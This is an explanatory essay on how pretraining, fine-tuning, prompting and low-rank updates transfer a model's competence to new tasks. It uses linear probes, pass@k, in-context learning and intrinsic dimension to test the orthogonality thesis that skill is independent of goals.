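# How far pretrained AI models can be steered to any goal: the evidence from transfer

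## What is pretraining, and why ask whether skill depends on goals?

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of building a modern AI model. A neural network learns to predict parts of a very large body of data from other parts, and nobody has to label the data by hand. Developers then adapt the network to particular work, such as answering questions, writing software or operating a web browser. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for any model that learns from broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of downstream tasks. A downstream task is any use of a pretrained model other than its pretraining objective, such as translating a contract or finding the error in a program. Researchers call this reuse of earlier learning "transfer".

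Transfer bears on the older philosophical question of whether an agent's skill depends on what it wants. Some philosophers have argued that it need not, so a highly capable machine could pursue a harmful or pointless aim as ably as a good one. Pretraining looks like evidence for that view, because the same network can become a tutor, a programmer or a writer of fraudulent emails after a little further work. The strength of this evidence depends on how much of the skill comes from pretraining and on what the later stages change.

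### Learning by prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that did come next. In the notation of *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), with the sign reversed so that lower is better, the loss over a text is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₀, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

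Here xₜ is the token at position t, and the sum runs over all positions after the first. The symbol θ stands for the network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers (often billions of them).

Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is Paris", and after "is" the model assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.60. The loss at that position is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51. If the probability were 0.05, the loss would be about 3.0. The training program calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly that way. This step pushes the score of "Paris" up in proportion to 0.40, the gap between its probability and 1, and every other token's score down in proportion to that token's probability. If the probability of "Paris" rises to 0.70, the loss falls to about 0.36. Pretraining starts with random weights and repeats this step over trillions of tokens.

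The formula has no term for usefulness, truth, or any purpose someone might later use the model for. Bommasani and colleagues describe pretraining as training a model on a surrogate task, often just as a means to an end. The model also doesn't have to predict text from left to right. BERT, one of their early examples of a foundation model, learned by filling in words missing from the middle of sentences.

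A base model is a model that has only been pretrained, and it continues whatever text it is given. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; revised September 2026) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied George W. Bush's name, then ran on into fragments about executive orders, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same Llama model further, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped. Both models produced the fact, but only the second responded as if it were answering a question.

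### From predictor to assistant

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and the training that turns the model into an assistant. In this stage the model continues to train on prediction, with the same kind of loss, on selected data. The term has no agreed definition, and *OctoThinker* (2025) traces it, on hearsay, to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. According to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), the data typically include code, mathematics and text formatted as instructions, mixed with some of the general material, and each phase starts from the previous phase's final weights. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the purpose as strengthening chosen abilities while keeping the general ones.

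Mid-training blurs the distinction between learning to predict text and learning how to behave. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of developing a family of open models from the Allen Institute. The researchers deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning traces in the mid-training data to prepare the models for later training. They then extended the models to handle long documents and released the result as Olmo 3 Base. So what is now called a "base model" has often already been trained on examples of the behaviour that later training is meant to produce.

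Post-training is all the later training that directs the model to particular tasks or behaviour, using demonstrations or reward. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers supply prompts with good answers. Lambert points out that the loss is the same as in pretraining but counts only the answer's tokens, so the model learns to write replies rather than prompts. SFT starts from the pretrained weights and changes them in smaller steps. For OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the peak learning rate, which sets the step size, dropped from 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining to 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT.

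In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. In the standard version the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores, so a lead of two points corresponds to a preference of about 88%. Training then maximises

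expected reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the model at the start of RL. A larger β keeps the two closer together. Developers add the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and training too hard on its score produces answers that score well but read badly. A related method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), takes less compute because it trains the model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Ettinger and colleagues used DPO for Olmo 3.

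The other source of reward is a program that checks the result, a method called RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a typical set of checks for a current open model: the training system compares mathematical answers with known solutions, tests whether a reply meets the formal constraints in its instructions, and runs code against test cases, rewarding only code that passes them all. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the model's developers chose such checks over human preferences because every prompt in their data allowed one, which let them avoid using a reward model whose noise might have swamped the signal. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on RL, Verma (2026) writes that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and verifiable rewards teach judgment.

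How RL changes a model's weights depends on what the model already produces. A common procedure samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of sixteen answers are correct, and correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.125. In the simplest form of the method, each correct answer then counts +0.875 and each wrong one −0.125, and the weights change to make the tokens of the correct answers more probable. If all sixteen are wrong, every difference is zero and the reward provides no signal for changing the weights. Verma devotes a chapter to this "cold start" problem.

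The stages use very different amounts of data. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts about 150 billion tokens for the middle stages of the smaller Olmo 3 model and 45 billion for the post-training of the whole family. The proportions vary between models. For SmolLM3, another open model, the same paper lists 8 trillion tokens for pretraining, 3.2 trillion for the middle stages and 37.5 billion for post-training. Token counts are a poor guide to how much computing each stage uses, and RL now takes a growing share of the computing.

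Recipes have also become more elaborate. Lambert writes that in 2026 developers commonly train a set of specialist models by further SFT and RL, then train a single model to imitate them all. Kimi K3 had nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 more than ten. The largest American companies publish much less. But *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news report on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, describes the same broad order, with training on public and proprietary data followed by fine-tuning towards values that the company had written down in a constitution.

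Some steering involves no training and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Bommasani and colleagues note that GPT-3, a model from 2020, could adapt to a new task from a description in its input, an ability that nobody had specifically trained for or anticipated. In few-shot prompting, the input also contains a few worked examples.

### Counting what a model can do: pass@k

A model that fails a problem once may solve it on the tenth try, because it draws its answers at random from the probabilities it has learned. Whether it "can" solve the problem then depends on how many tries it gets. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p per try,

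pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

since (1 − p)^k is the chance that k independent tries all fail. With p = 2%, one try nearly always fails, yet 64 tries succeed about 73% of the time. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) sets out this model and averages the result over all the problems in a test.

Because the score at k = 1 is an average, two very different models can get the same score. If one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, and another solves each problem half of the time, both score 50% at k = 1. At k = 64, the first still scores 50%, while the second scores practically 100%.

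Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, took the measure from earlier work on turning pseudocode into programs and made it standard. They tested Codex, a GPT model they had trained further on public code, on 164 hand-written programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. The paper shows three example problems, which Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per try. By the formula, Codex would have about a 39% chance of solving the hardest of the three at least once in a hundred tries.

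In practice nobody knows p, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives a figure that is too low on average. Chen and colleagues therefore generated n = 200 answers per problem, counted the correct ones, c, and calculated the chance that k answers picked from the 200 would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 4 correct answers out of 200 and k = 64, this comes to 79%, against 73% from the simple formula. The estimate presupposes that the samples are independent draws from the model, a condition that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) finds broken when people count the test cases of one submission as if they were separate attempts.

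A high pass@k is also useful only if someone can recognise the right answer. When a version of Codex with extra training on correct functions generated a hundred samples per problem, at least one passed the tests on 77.5% of problems. When Chen and colleagues instead chose a single sample without running the tests, using the model's highest average log-probability per token, the chosen sample passed on 44.5%.

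The measure can distinguish two possible effects of post-training. Elicitation makes reliable a behaviour that the base model could already produce within a feasible number of samples, as when training raises p on a problem from 2% to 90%. Capability creation enables a model to do something its base model could not do within any feasible number of samples. Researchers choose what counts as "feasible", so studies that set the limit at different values of k can reach different conclusions about the same model.

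### Skill, tasks and final goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the best-known statement of the idea that skill and goals can vary independently. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) holds that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and "final goal" to mean something an agent pursues for its own sake. On this view, a very intelligent machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach.

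Bostrom allows some exceptions. For instance, a very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated motives. He adds that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might still be hard in practice. Other writers have defended weaker and stronger versions of the thesis.

Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, conclude from the thesis that a system will not develop good goals simply by becoming smarter. They also stress that the thesis applies only to end goals. Agents with very different end goals would often share intermediate ones, such as gaining resources or improving their own abilities, because these help with almost anything.

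A task is different from a final goal, which is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An agent might repair a payroll program to help the staff, to earn money for an unrelated project, or to get into the firm's accounts, and the repaired program could look the same in each case. A new instruction from a user changes a model's task, but it may or may not change the model's final goals, if the model has any.

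With these terms in place, the argument from transfer runs as follows.

1. Most of a model's competence comes from a stage of training that serves no particular downstream goal.
2. Cheap steering then directs that competence to very varied objectives.
3. Developers will build future agents in the same way.
4. So the competence of future agents will be largely independent of their goals.

This conclusion is about the agents people are likely to build, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible. If it is right, having a harmful goal, whether by accident or by design, would not make an agent less capable. Otherwise, strange goals might reduce an agent's skill, which would matter when estimating the danger.

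Experiments can test the first two premises. The claim that most competence comes from pretraining would fail if much of what the best models can do first appeared during RL. Lambert holds a version of this claim, which he calls the elicitation theory of post-training, but expects it to remain correct only where post-training is light. Whether the claim about steering holds depends on how many examples, how much computing or how much change to the weights it allows, and on how far the objectives range beyond what people ordinarily want done. The third premise is a forecast, and developers could prove it wrong by training agents on reward from the start.

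The conclusion needs two further assumptions. The first is that what holds for tasks also holds for final goals, since nearly all the objectives developers steer models toward today are tasks. The second is that the skill a model gains from predicting human text is goal-independent competence, meaning that it serves an agent about equally well whatever the agent's final goal is. An agent whose final goal is to count grains of sand could then use that skill as fully as a doctor could.

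## How useful are a pretrained model's internal features for tasks it was never trained on?

The argument from transfer assumes that most of a model's competence comes from pretraining. Researchers can test this by freezing the pretrained network and checking how useful its features are for a new task. Features are the long lists of numbers that a network computes from each photograph, sentence or video clip on the way from input to output. If a very simple program can solve the new task from those numbers alone, the network has probably already computed most of what the task requires.

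### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the internal features of a model whose own weights stay fixed. Suppose a researcher wants to sort photographs into ten kinds of animal. The researcher runs each labelled photograph through the frozen network and records, say, 1,000 features for it. The probe gives every class a score, which is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

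score of class c = w_c · x + b_c

Here x is the list of features, and w_c and b_c are the weights and the constant for class c. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the right class tends to get the highest score. The researcher then measures accuracy on photographs not used in training. With ten classes and 1,000 features, the probe has 10,000 weights and ten constants, while the network may contain billions of weights that never change. The features need computing only once, so *CanViT* (2026) saved the features of five vision models to disk before training any probe.

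A linear probe is a deliberately weak classifier. It can add up evidence from different features, but it can't learn that one feature counts for a class when a second feature is present and against it otherwise. When a linear probe succeeds, flat boundaries in the feature space must already largely separate the classes.

### Results with frozen features

More than a decade ago, computer-vision researchers noticed that networks trained on hand-labelled photographs learned features that worked well for other tasks. Later methods removed the need for hand labels. SimCLR, from 2020, trains a network to give two altered versions of the same photograph similar features and different photographs dissimilar ones. CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, learns to match images with their captions. DINOv2, released by Meta in 2023, was the first model trained on images alone to match or beat open versions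 of CLIP on a range of tasks.

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to DINOv2 with 6.7 billion weights. The model is trained to produce matching features for different crops of an image and to fill in the features of hidden patches. A linear probe that uses its 4,096 features to sort images into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, has about 4.1 million weights, or 0.06% as many as the model. The table uses linear probes to compare DINOv3 with the better of two leading caption-trained models on each task.

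| Task | DINOv3 | Best caption-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Naming objects (ImageNet), accuracy | 88.4% | 89.3% |
| Naming objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet), accuracy | 79.0% | 80.2% |
| Naming plant and animal species (iNaturalist 2021), accuracy | 89.8% | 87.0% |
| Outlining objects and surfaces (ADE20k), overlap with the true regions | 55.9% | 42.7% |
| Estimating depth indoors (NYUv2), error, lower is better | 0.309 | 0.494 |

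One frozen network supports tasks as different as recognising a beetle and judging the distance to a wall. With a larger trained part on top, it also competes with specialised systems. Siméoni and colleagues trained an object detector with 100 million weights on the frozen features, and it scored 66.1 on a standard test. The best competing detector, whose developers had retrained all of its two billion weights, scored 66.0.

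Although the pretraining used no labels, it was partly tailored to these tasks. The developers picked some of the training data for its resemblance to datasets relevant to downstream tasks, and a tenth of the training steps used ImageNet photographs without their labels. In a shorter trial run, replacing raw web images with the selected mixture raised accuracy at identifying species from 70.1% to 87.0%, but raised ImageNet accuracy only from 84.8% to 87.2%. With longer training, the model kept getting better at naming objects, but its ability to outline them declined after about 200,000 steps. The developers noticed the decline because they were testing that ability, and they added a new term to the loss to repair it.

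Video models also learn features that are useful for many tasks, though not equally for all. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) trained a network on more than a million hours of video to predict the features of hidden parts of clips, rather than their pixels. A probe on the frozen network then named the action in a clip correctly 77.3% of the time on Something-Something v2, a test with 174 classes such as pushing an object left or right. On a test of predicting a cook's action one second ahead, the right action was among the top five guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over the kinds of action. The previous best system, a language model with eight billion weights trained for this task, scored 12.1 points lower. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026), an updated version, raised the two scores slightly, to 77.7% and 40.8%.

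These video probes are small four-layer networks, not linear probes, and they learn which parts of a clip to attend to, so they contribute some skill of their own. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (Bardes et al., 2024) reports that DINOv2's frozen features scored 78.4% on an action-recognition test with a linear probe and 83.4% with an attentive one. Assran and colleagues also selected many of their pretraining videos to resemble the training sets of the benchmarks, including the cooking one, though they kept the videos used for the final scores out of that pool.

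The same frozen video network can also help control a robot. Assran and colleagues trained a second network, with 300 million weights, on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict how the features would change after each movement. The system could then use these predictions to search for movements that would bring the scene closer to a picture of the desired result. The robot arm picked up and placed objects in two laboratories where the researchers had collected no training data. They could give it a new goal by changing the picture, without changing any weights.

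How useful the features are depends on how the network was pretrained. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) attached identical predictors and planners to four frozen video networks of equal size. In a simulated manipulation task, planners using the two V-JEPA models succeeded in nearly every episode, while those using a network trained to reconstruct pixels or one trained partly on captions failed in most. The networks also differed in their training data, but the original V-JEPA closely matched V-JEPA 2 on recognition tests with about a tenth of the data, which suggests that the training objective mattered more than the data.

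In satellite mapping, labels are scarce and the tasks are far from recognising objects in photographs. Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEarth Foundations*, trained a network of about 480 million weights to summarise a year of observations of each ten-metre square of land in 64 numbers. A linear classifier for six types of land cover needs only 390 weights and constants to use these summaries. The researchers tested them on 15 mapping tasks, including crops, tree types and water loss from the ground, with at most 300 labelled examples per class. With linear models or a simple comparison with the nearest labelled examples, the summaries gave about 24% less error on average than the next-best method for each task. The advantage shrank to about 4% with a single example per class. Some of the pretraining data carried human annotations, including a land-cover map and Wikipedia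 articles. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Celebrating a year of Tessera embeddings and releasing GeoTessera 0.10*, describes wide adoption of TESSERA, another set of ready-made satellite features.

No single model's features are best for every task. At finding another photograph of the same museum piece, DINOv3 scores 55.4 and SigLIP 2, which was trained on captions, scores 13.9. But in *When Does Geometric View Synthesis Help Wine Label Retrieval?* (2026), a frozen SigLIP 2 model picked the right wine label out of 1,000 94.7% of the time, compared with 34.1% for a small, early DINO model. The difference in size explains some of that gap, but caption training probably also helps with objects that people tell apart by the words on them.

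Some information is hard to extract from any current model's features. *Clipstral* (Csákány, 2026) tested 14 image-text models on recognising small details in large photographs, and all scored within ten points of chance. The models matched images to class names without a trained probe, so a probe might have recovered more. *PoseBench* (2026) cites earlier work in which frozen vision models encoded surfaces well from one viewpoint but inconsistently when the viewpoint changed a lot. In *Who Needs Labels?* (2026), SigLIP 2's frozen features scored only 11.3 out of 100 for accuracy on photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations. Training the network further on such images, guided by information stored with them, raised the score to 21.4.

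Xu (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, questions whether vision needs its own pretraining stage. Many language models that accept images contain a separately pretrained vision network. Xu trained comparable systems with the same total computing and found that a vision network trained from scratch together with the language model did just as well, even when the separate network's pretraining was left out of the total. The joint training was itself broad pretraining, so the result doesn't weaken the case for learning general features. It shows that good features can come from training on several things at once, so a model having them doesn't prove that it needed a separate first stage.

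### Why prediction can produce reusable features

Lee, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, proved that under certain conditions, learning to predict one part of the data from another makes a later task linear. Call the visible part of an input X₁, the hidden part X₂ and the label of the later task Y. Suppose that, once the label is known, X₁ says nothing more about X₂. Statisticians call this conditional independence. The best possible prediction of the hidden part is then

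E[X₂ | X₁] = Σ_y P(Y = y | X₁) · E[X₂ | Y = y]

It is an average of each class's typical hidden part, weighted by how probable the class is given the visible part.

Suppose a network is pretrained to predict the background colour of a black-and-white photograph, and the later task is to tell deserts from seas. Deserts have an average colour of (0.8, 0.6, 0.4) in red, green and blue, and seas (0.1, 0.3, 0.7). For a photograph that is 70% likely to show a desert, the best colour prediction is 0.7 times the first plus 0.3 times the second, or (0.59, 0.51, 0.49). Subtracting 0.1 from the predicted red and dividing by 0.7 recovers the probability of a desert. Recognising a desert from raw grey pixels may be very complicated, but the network already had to do this to predict the colour. The remaining step is linear, and the number of labelled examples needed to learn it grows roughly with the number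 of classes, not the number of pixels.

The proof requires the hidden parts to differ enough between classes. If lakes and seas had the same average colour, predicting colour would not require the network to tell them apart. Lee and colleagues concede that exact conditional independence rarely holds in practice. Photographs of deserts, for example, differ in sand and light, and the visible part of each gives clues about both in the hidden part. Their main theorem therefore allows for further hidden variables, such as architectural style in pictures of buildings, and for some remaining dependence, with an error that grows in proportion to that dependence. The guarantee still covers only labels that help explain how the parts of the data are related.

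*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) starts from the observation that many classification tasks amount to completing a sentence. One can judge whether a film review is favourable by adding "This movie is" to the end and comparing the probabilities that the next word is "good" or "boring". This comparison is a linear classifier on the model's next-word probabilities, with a positive weight for "good", a negative weight for "boring" and zero for irrelevant words. The paper calls a task "natural" if a classifier of this kind, with weights of limited size, solves it well using the true next-word probabilities.

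"A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks" proves that if a language model's average prediction loss is within ε of the best possible, a linear classifier can use its features to solve natural tasks with an additional error of order √ε. Cutting ε to a quarter halves that part of the bound. In the paper's experiments, the probabilities the model assigned to a small set of words were enough to classify film reviews and sort news articles by subject.

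The theorem depends heavily on its definition of a natural task. Whether a review contains an even number of letters is a clear question, but people don't choose their next word according to the answer, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also applies only to classifying text, not to writing a program or carrying out a long plan, which require much more than predicting a single label.

### Do different models learn the same features?

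In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it, models converge toward a shared statistical representation of the world as they become more capable, even when they differ in design, training data or type of input. A model of images and a model of text would then treat the same things as similar, which would suggest that their features don't depend mainly on the training objective.

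One way to test whether two models represent items similarly is to give both the same 1,000 items, as pictures to one and as captions to the other. For each item, the researcher lists the ten others with the most similar features in each model and counts how many appear in both lists. Unrelated models' lists would overlap by about 1% by chance. Other measures compare the whole pattern of distances between items. In early results, similarity rose on several measures as models became more capable.

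*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) found two sources of inflation in scores of how similar two models' internal features are. Networks with more features can look more alike by chance. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and keep the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances at a high score. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of items between the models to measure how high a score chance alone produces. After the correction, the trend toward agreement on the overall pattern largely disappeared. Agreement on which items are close neighbours remained, but not on how close they are.

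Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can itself remove a trend when researchers apply it to the best match over many layers. They consider overall convergence an open question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that even real convergence wouldn't establish that the models represent a single underlying reality, because the agreement could come from correlations unrelated to any such reality.

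The surviving result modestly supports the view that useful features don't depend on one training method. But large models learn from overlapping collections of photographs and text, and people chose what to photograph and write about. Two models may therefore both represent spaniels as similar to terriers because the animals are alike, because people photograph and describe them in similar ways, or both.

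### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it might learn the task itself. Suppose a probe assigns parts of speech to words. It could memorise that "walk" is a verb and "table" a noun without using anything the language model has learned about grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a check for this. They give each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, relabel all the text accordingly, and train the same kind of probe on the result. Success on this control task should reflect only the probe's ability to memorise. They define

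selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy, which is one reason to prefer them.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the control's assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. One probe in the paper scored about 94% on real parts of speech and 74% on random ones, although other tests suggested that it relied little on its own learning. Features that identify each word clearly also make it easier to learn a random label for each word, so low selectivity (a small gap between the two scores) doesn't show that the features lack grammatical information.

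Researchers still use such controls and adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning would lead to a correct answer when inserted into another run. Earlier states led to correct answers more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. To check for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis did better than their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

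A pretrained model's accuracy should also be compared with what simple or random features achieve, because even a network with random weights passes on much of the information in its input, and a linear classifier can often use it. MOSAIKS, one of AlphaEarth's rivals, filters satellite images through small patches picked at random, with no pretraining by prediction. It explained 69% of the variation in how strongly the ground radiates heat, against AlphaEarth's 72%. The evidence that pretraining helped is much stronger for water loss from the ground, where AlphaEarth explained 58% of the variation and no rival explained more than 20%.

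A probe can also read information that the model doesn't use. For example, a language model's features might reveal which country a user comes from, even though later layers ignore it. To test whether the model uses a feature, researchers have to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes, for instance by inserting an internal state from one run into another. Good probe results therefore show that pretraining has made certain distinctions available, but not that the model would use them in pursuing a goal.

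People designed the tests described here around things they care about, such as species, crops, kitchen work and the opinions in film reviews, and developers often chose pretraining data with similar uses in mind. Good results on these tests therefore don't show that the features suit every task, and no set of features could serve every conceivable task equally well. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that when there are well over two examples per feature, a linear classifier can reproduce only a tiny fraction of the ways to divide the examples into two groups. With 4,096 features and a million photographs, that fraction is practically zero.

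But nearly all of those divisions are arbitrary, and an agent with a strange final goal needn't depend on them. A machine whose only goal was to count grains of sand would still have to tell sand from water, judge distances and detect the incoming tide.

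## How little does it take to turn a pretrained model to a new task?

A linear probe can only sort inputs into classes. To make a pretrained language model write a program or advise a customer, developers have to direct the whole network. They can do this with a few lines of text, a handful of trained numbers or a small set of sample answers. These are too small to contain a complicated skill, which is evidence that they pick out one the model already has, or nearly has.

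### Examples in the prompt

In 2020, adapting a language model to a task usually meant training it further on thousands of labelled examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a model could perform new tasks without this further training. The researchers trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, and then tested it on more than two dozen datasets without changing the weights. In the zero-shot condition, the input contained only an instruction. The one-shot condition added one worked example, and the few-shot condition added as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100.

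On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example added and 71.2% with more. The last score was a record for systems answering from memory, including those trained for the quiz. GPT-3 reached nine-tenths of that score with the instruction alone. Knowing the answer to one quiz question rarely helps with another, so the examples mainly showed GPT-3 what kind of answer to give. Examples helped less on tasks where GPT-3 was weak. It struggled even with them on ANLI, a hard test of whether one statement follows from another. Larger models generally gained more from examples than smaller ones.

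Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one it met in pretraining. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, developed the recognition account mathematically. They assume that each pretraining document follows a hidden pattern, which they call a concept. Short biographies, for example, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out which concept the document follows. A prompt full of examples sets it the same problem:

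p(output | prompt) = Σ_c p(output | c, prompt) · p(c | prompt)

The sum runs over all concepts c. Each concept's prediction counts in proportion to how probable the concept is, given the prompt.

Suppose a prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was", and only two concepts are possible, one in which nationalities follow names and one in which occupations do. Before any examples, the model gives the nationality concept a probability of 20%. If each example is ten times as probable under that concept as under the other, the concept's probability rises to 71% after Einstein and 96% after Gandhi. If "Polish" has a probability of 90% under the nationality concept and zero under the other, the overall probability of "Polish" rises from 18% to 64% to 87%. The examples raise it only by making the nationality concept more probable, since they contain no information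 about Curie.

A prompt like this is unusual text, since few biographies jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the model's predictions still approach the best possible as examples accumulate. The proof assumes that the right concept occurred in pretraining and that each example adds more evidence for it than the unnatural joins between examples take away. In experiments with a small artificial language built from five concepts, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. More examples didn't help a model pretrained on only one concept, and prompting failed for concepts absent from the pretraining data.

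Real language models fit this account only loosely. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites a test in which language models broke a rule that any Bayesian learner must obey. When the order of the data carries no information, the learner's forecasts should not drift, on average, as it receives more samples drawn from its own predictions. A survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), covers later Bayesian accounts and also reports that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, handled classes of mathematical function missing from their pretraining. Examples may therefore sometimes do more than select something the model learned in pretraining. A long prompt can also carry new information, such as the manual for an unfamiliar programming language, so the case for selection is strongest when the prompt is short.

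Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, supplied no correct answers. They gave base models a list of moral claims, such as that it is polite to quit a job without notice, and used an algorithm to label each claim true or false. The algorithm favours sets of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others, and penalises contradictions. On a collection of everyday moral judgements, the labels found with each of four models matched those of human annotators at least 81% of the time. One of these models, Llama 3.1 8B, had done barely better than chance when the researchers asked it directly. On questions about which of two experiences was more pleasant, the same model improved only from 52% to 60%. Alizadeh and colleagues note that the algorithm seems to work only when the concept is already salient to the base model.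 This fits the recognition account, and it suggests that common moral opinion is much easier to elicit than a moral view that few people have written down.

### A handful of trained numbers

Training the weights can change a model more deeply than a prompt can, but the change can also be very small. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, let training choose only d numbers and used a fixed random rule to spread them over all the weights:

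θ = θ₀ + P(z)

Here θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights, z for the d trainable numbers and P for the fixed random rule. When every number in z is zero, the model is the pretrained one. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d at which the model reaches 90% of the score it gets when all its weights are trainable.

To reach 90% of the accuracy of full training, RoBERTa-Large, a language model with hundreds of millions of weights, needed only 207 trained numbers to judge whether two sentences were paraphrases and 774 to judge whether two questions meant the same thing. The 207 numbers take up less than a kilobyte. But the 90% threshold is lenient. If full training reaches 85% on a yes-or-no task, the threshold is 76.5%. Random guessing scores 50%, so the small update has to deliver only about three-quarters of the improvement over guessing.

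The trend during pretraining is stronger evidence. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. It kept falling, although the pretraining never used those tasks. Pretraining had evidently taught the model some of what it would otherwise have had to learn from training on each task. Intrinsic dimension was higher for hard tasks such as ANLI than for easy ones such as telling good reviews from bad, and across more than a dozen existing models, it was generally lower for larger models. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) finds that the intrinsic dimension for maths problems also falls when the worked solutions used for training follow a more effective style of reasoning.

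Low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, is the most widely used way of making small updates. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is small. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-1 update to it has 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192 trainable numbers, or 0.05% as many. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so for an input x the update adds b · (a · x) to the layer's output. This adds the pattern b in proportion to how strongly the pattern a is present in the input. On GPT-3, LoRA did at least as well as training every weight, with 10,000 times fewer trainable numbers.

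Small updates are especially effective in RL. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), researchers trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems, rewarding correct answers. A rank-1 update, with about three million trainable numbers across the whole model, did as well as training all eight billion weights. The researchers had expected this, since each scored answer conveys only about one bit of information. They chose Llama because Qwen models were pretrained on material that improves maths, which makes it harder to tell what RL adds. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites a project that used small RL updates to substantially improve the reasoning of a model with 1.5 billion weights for about nine dollars.

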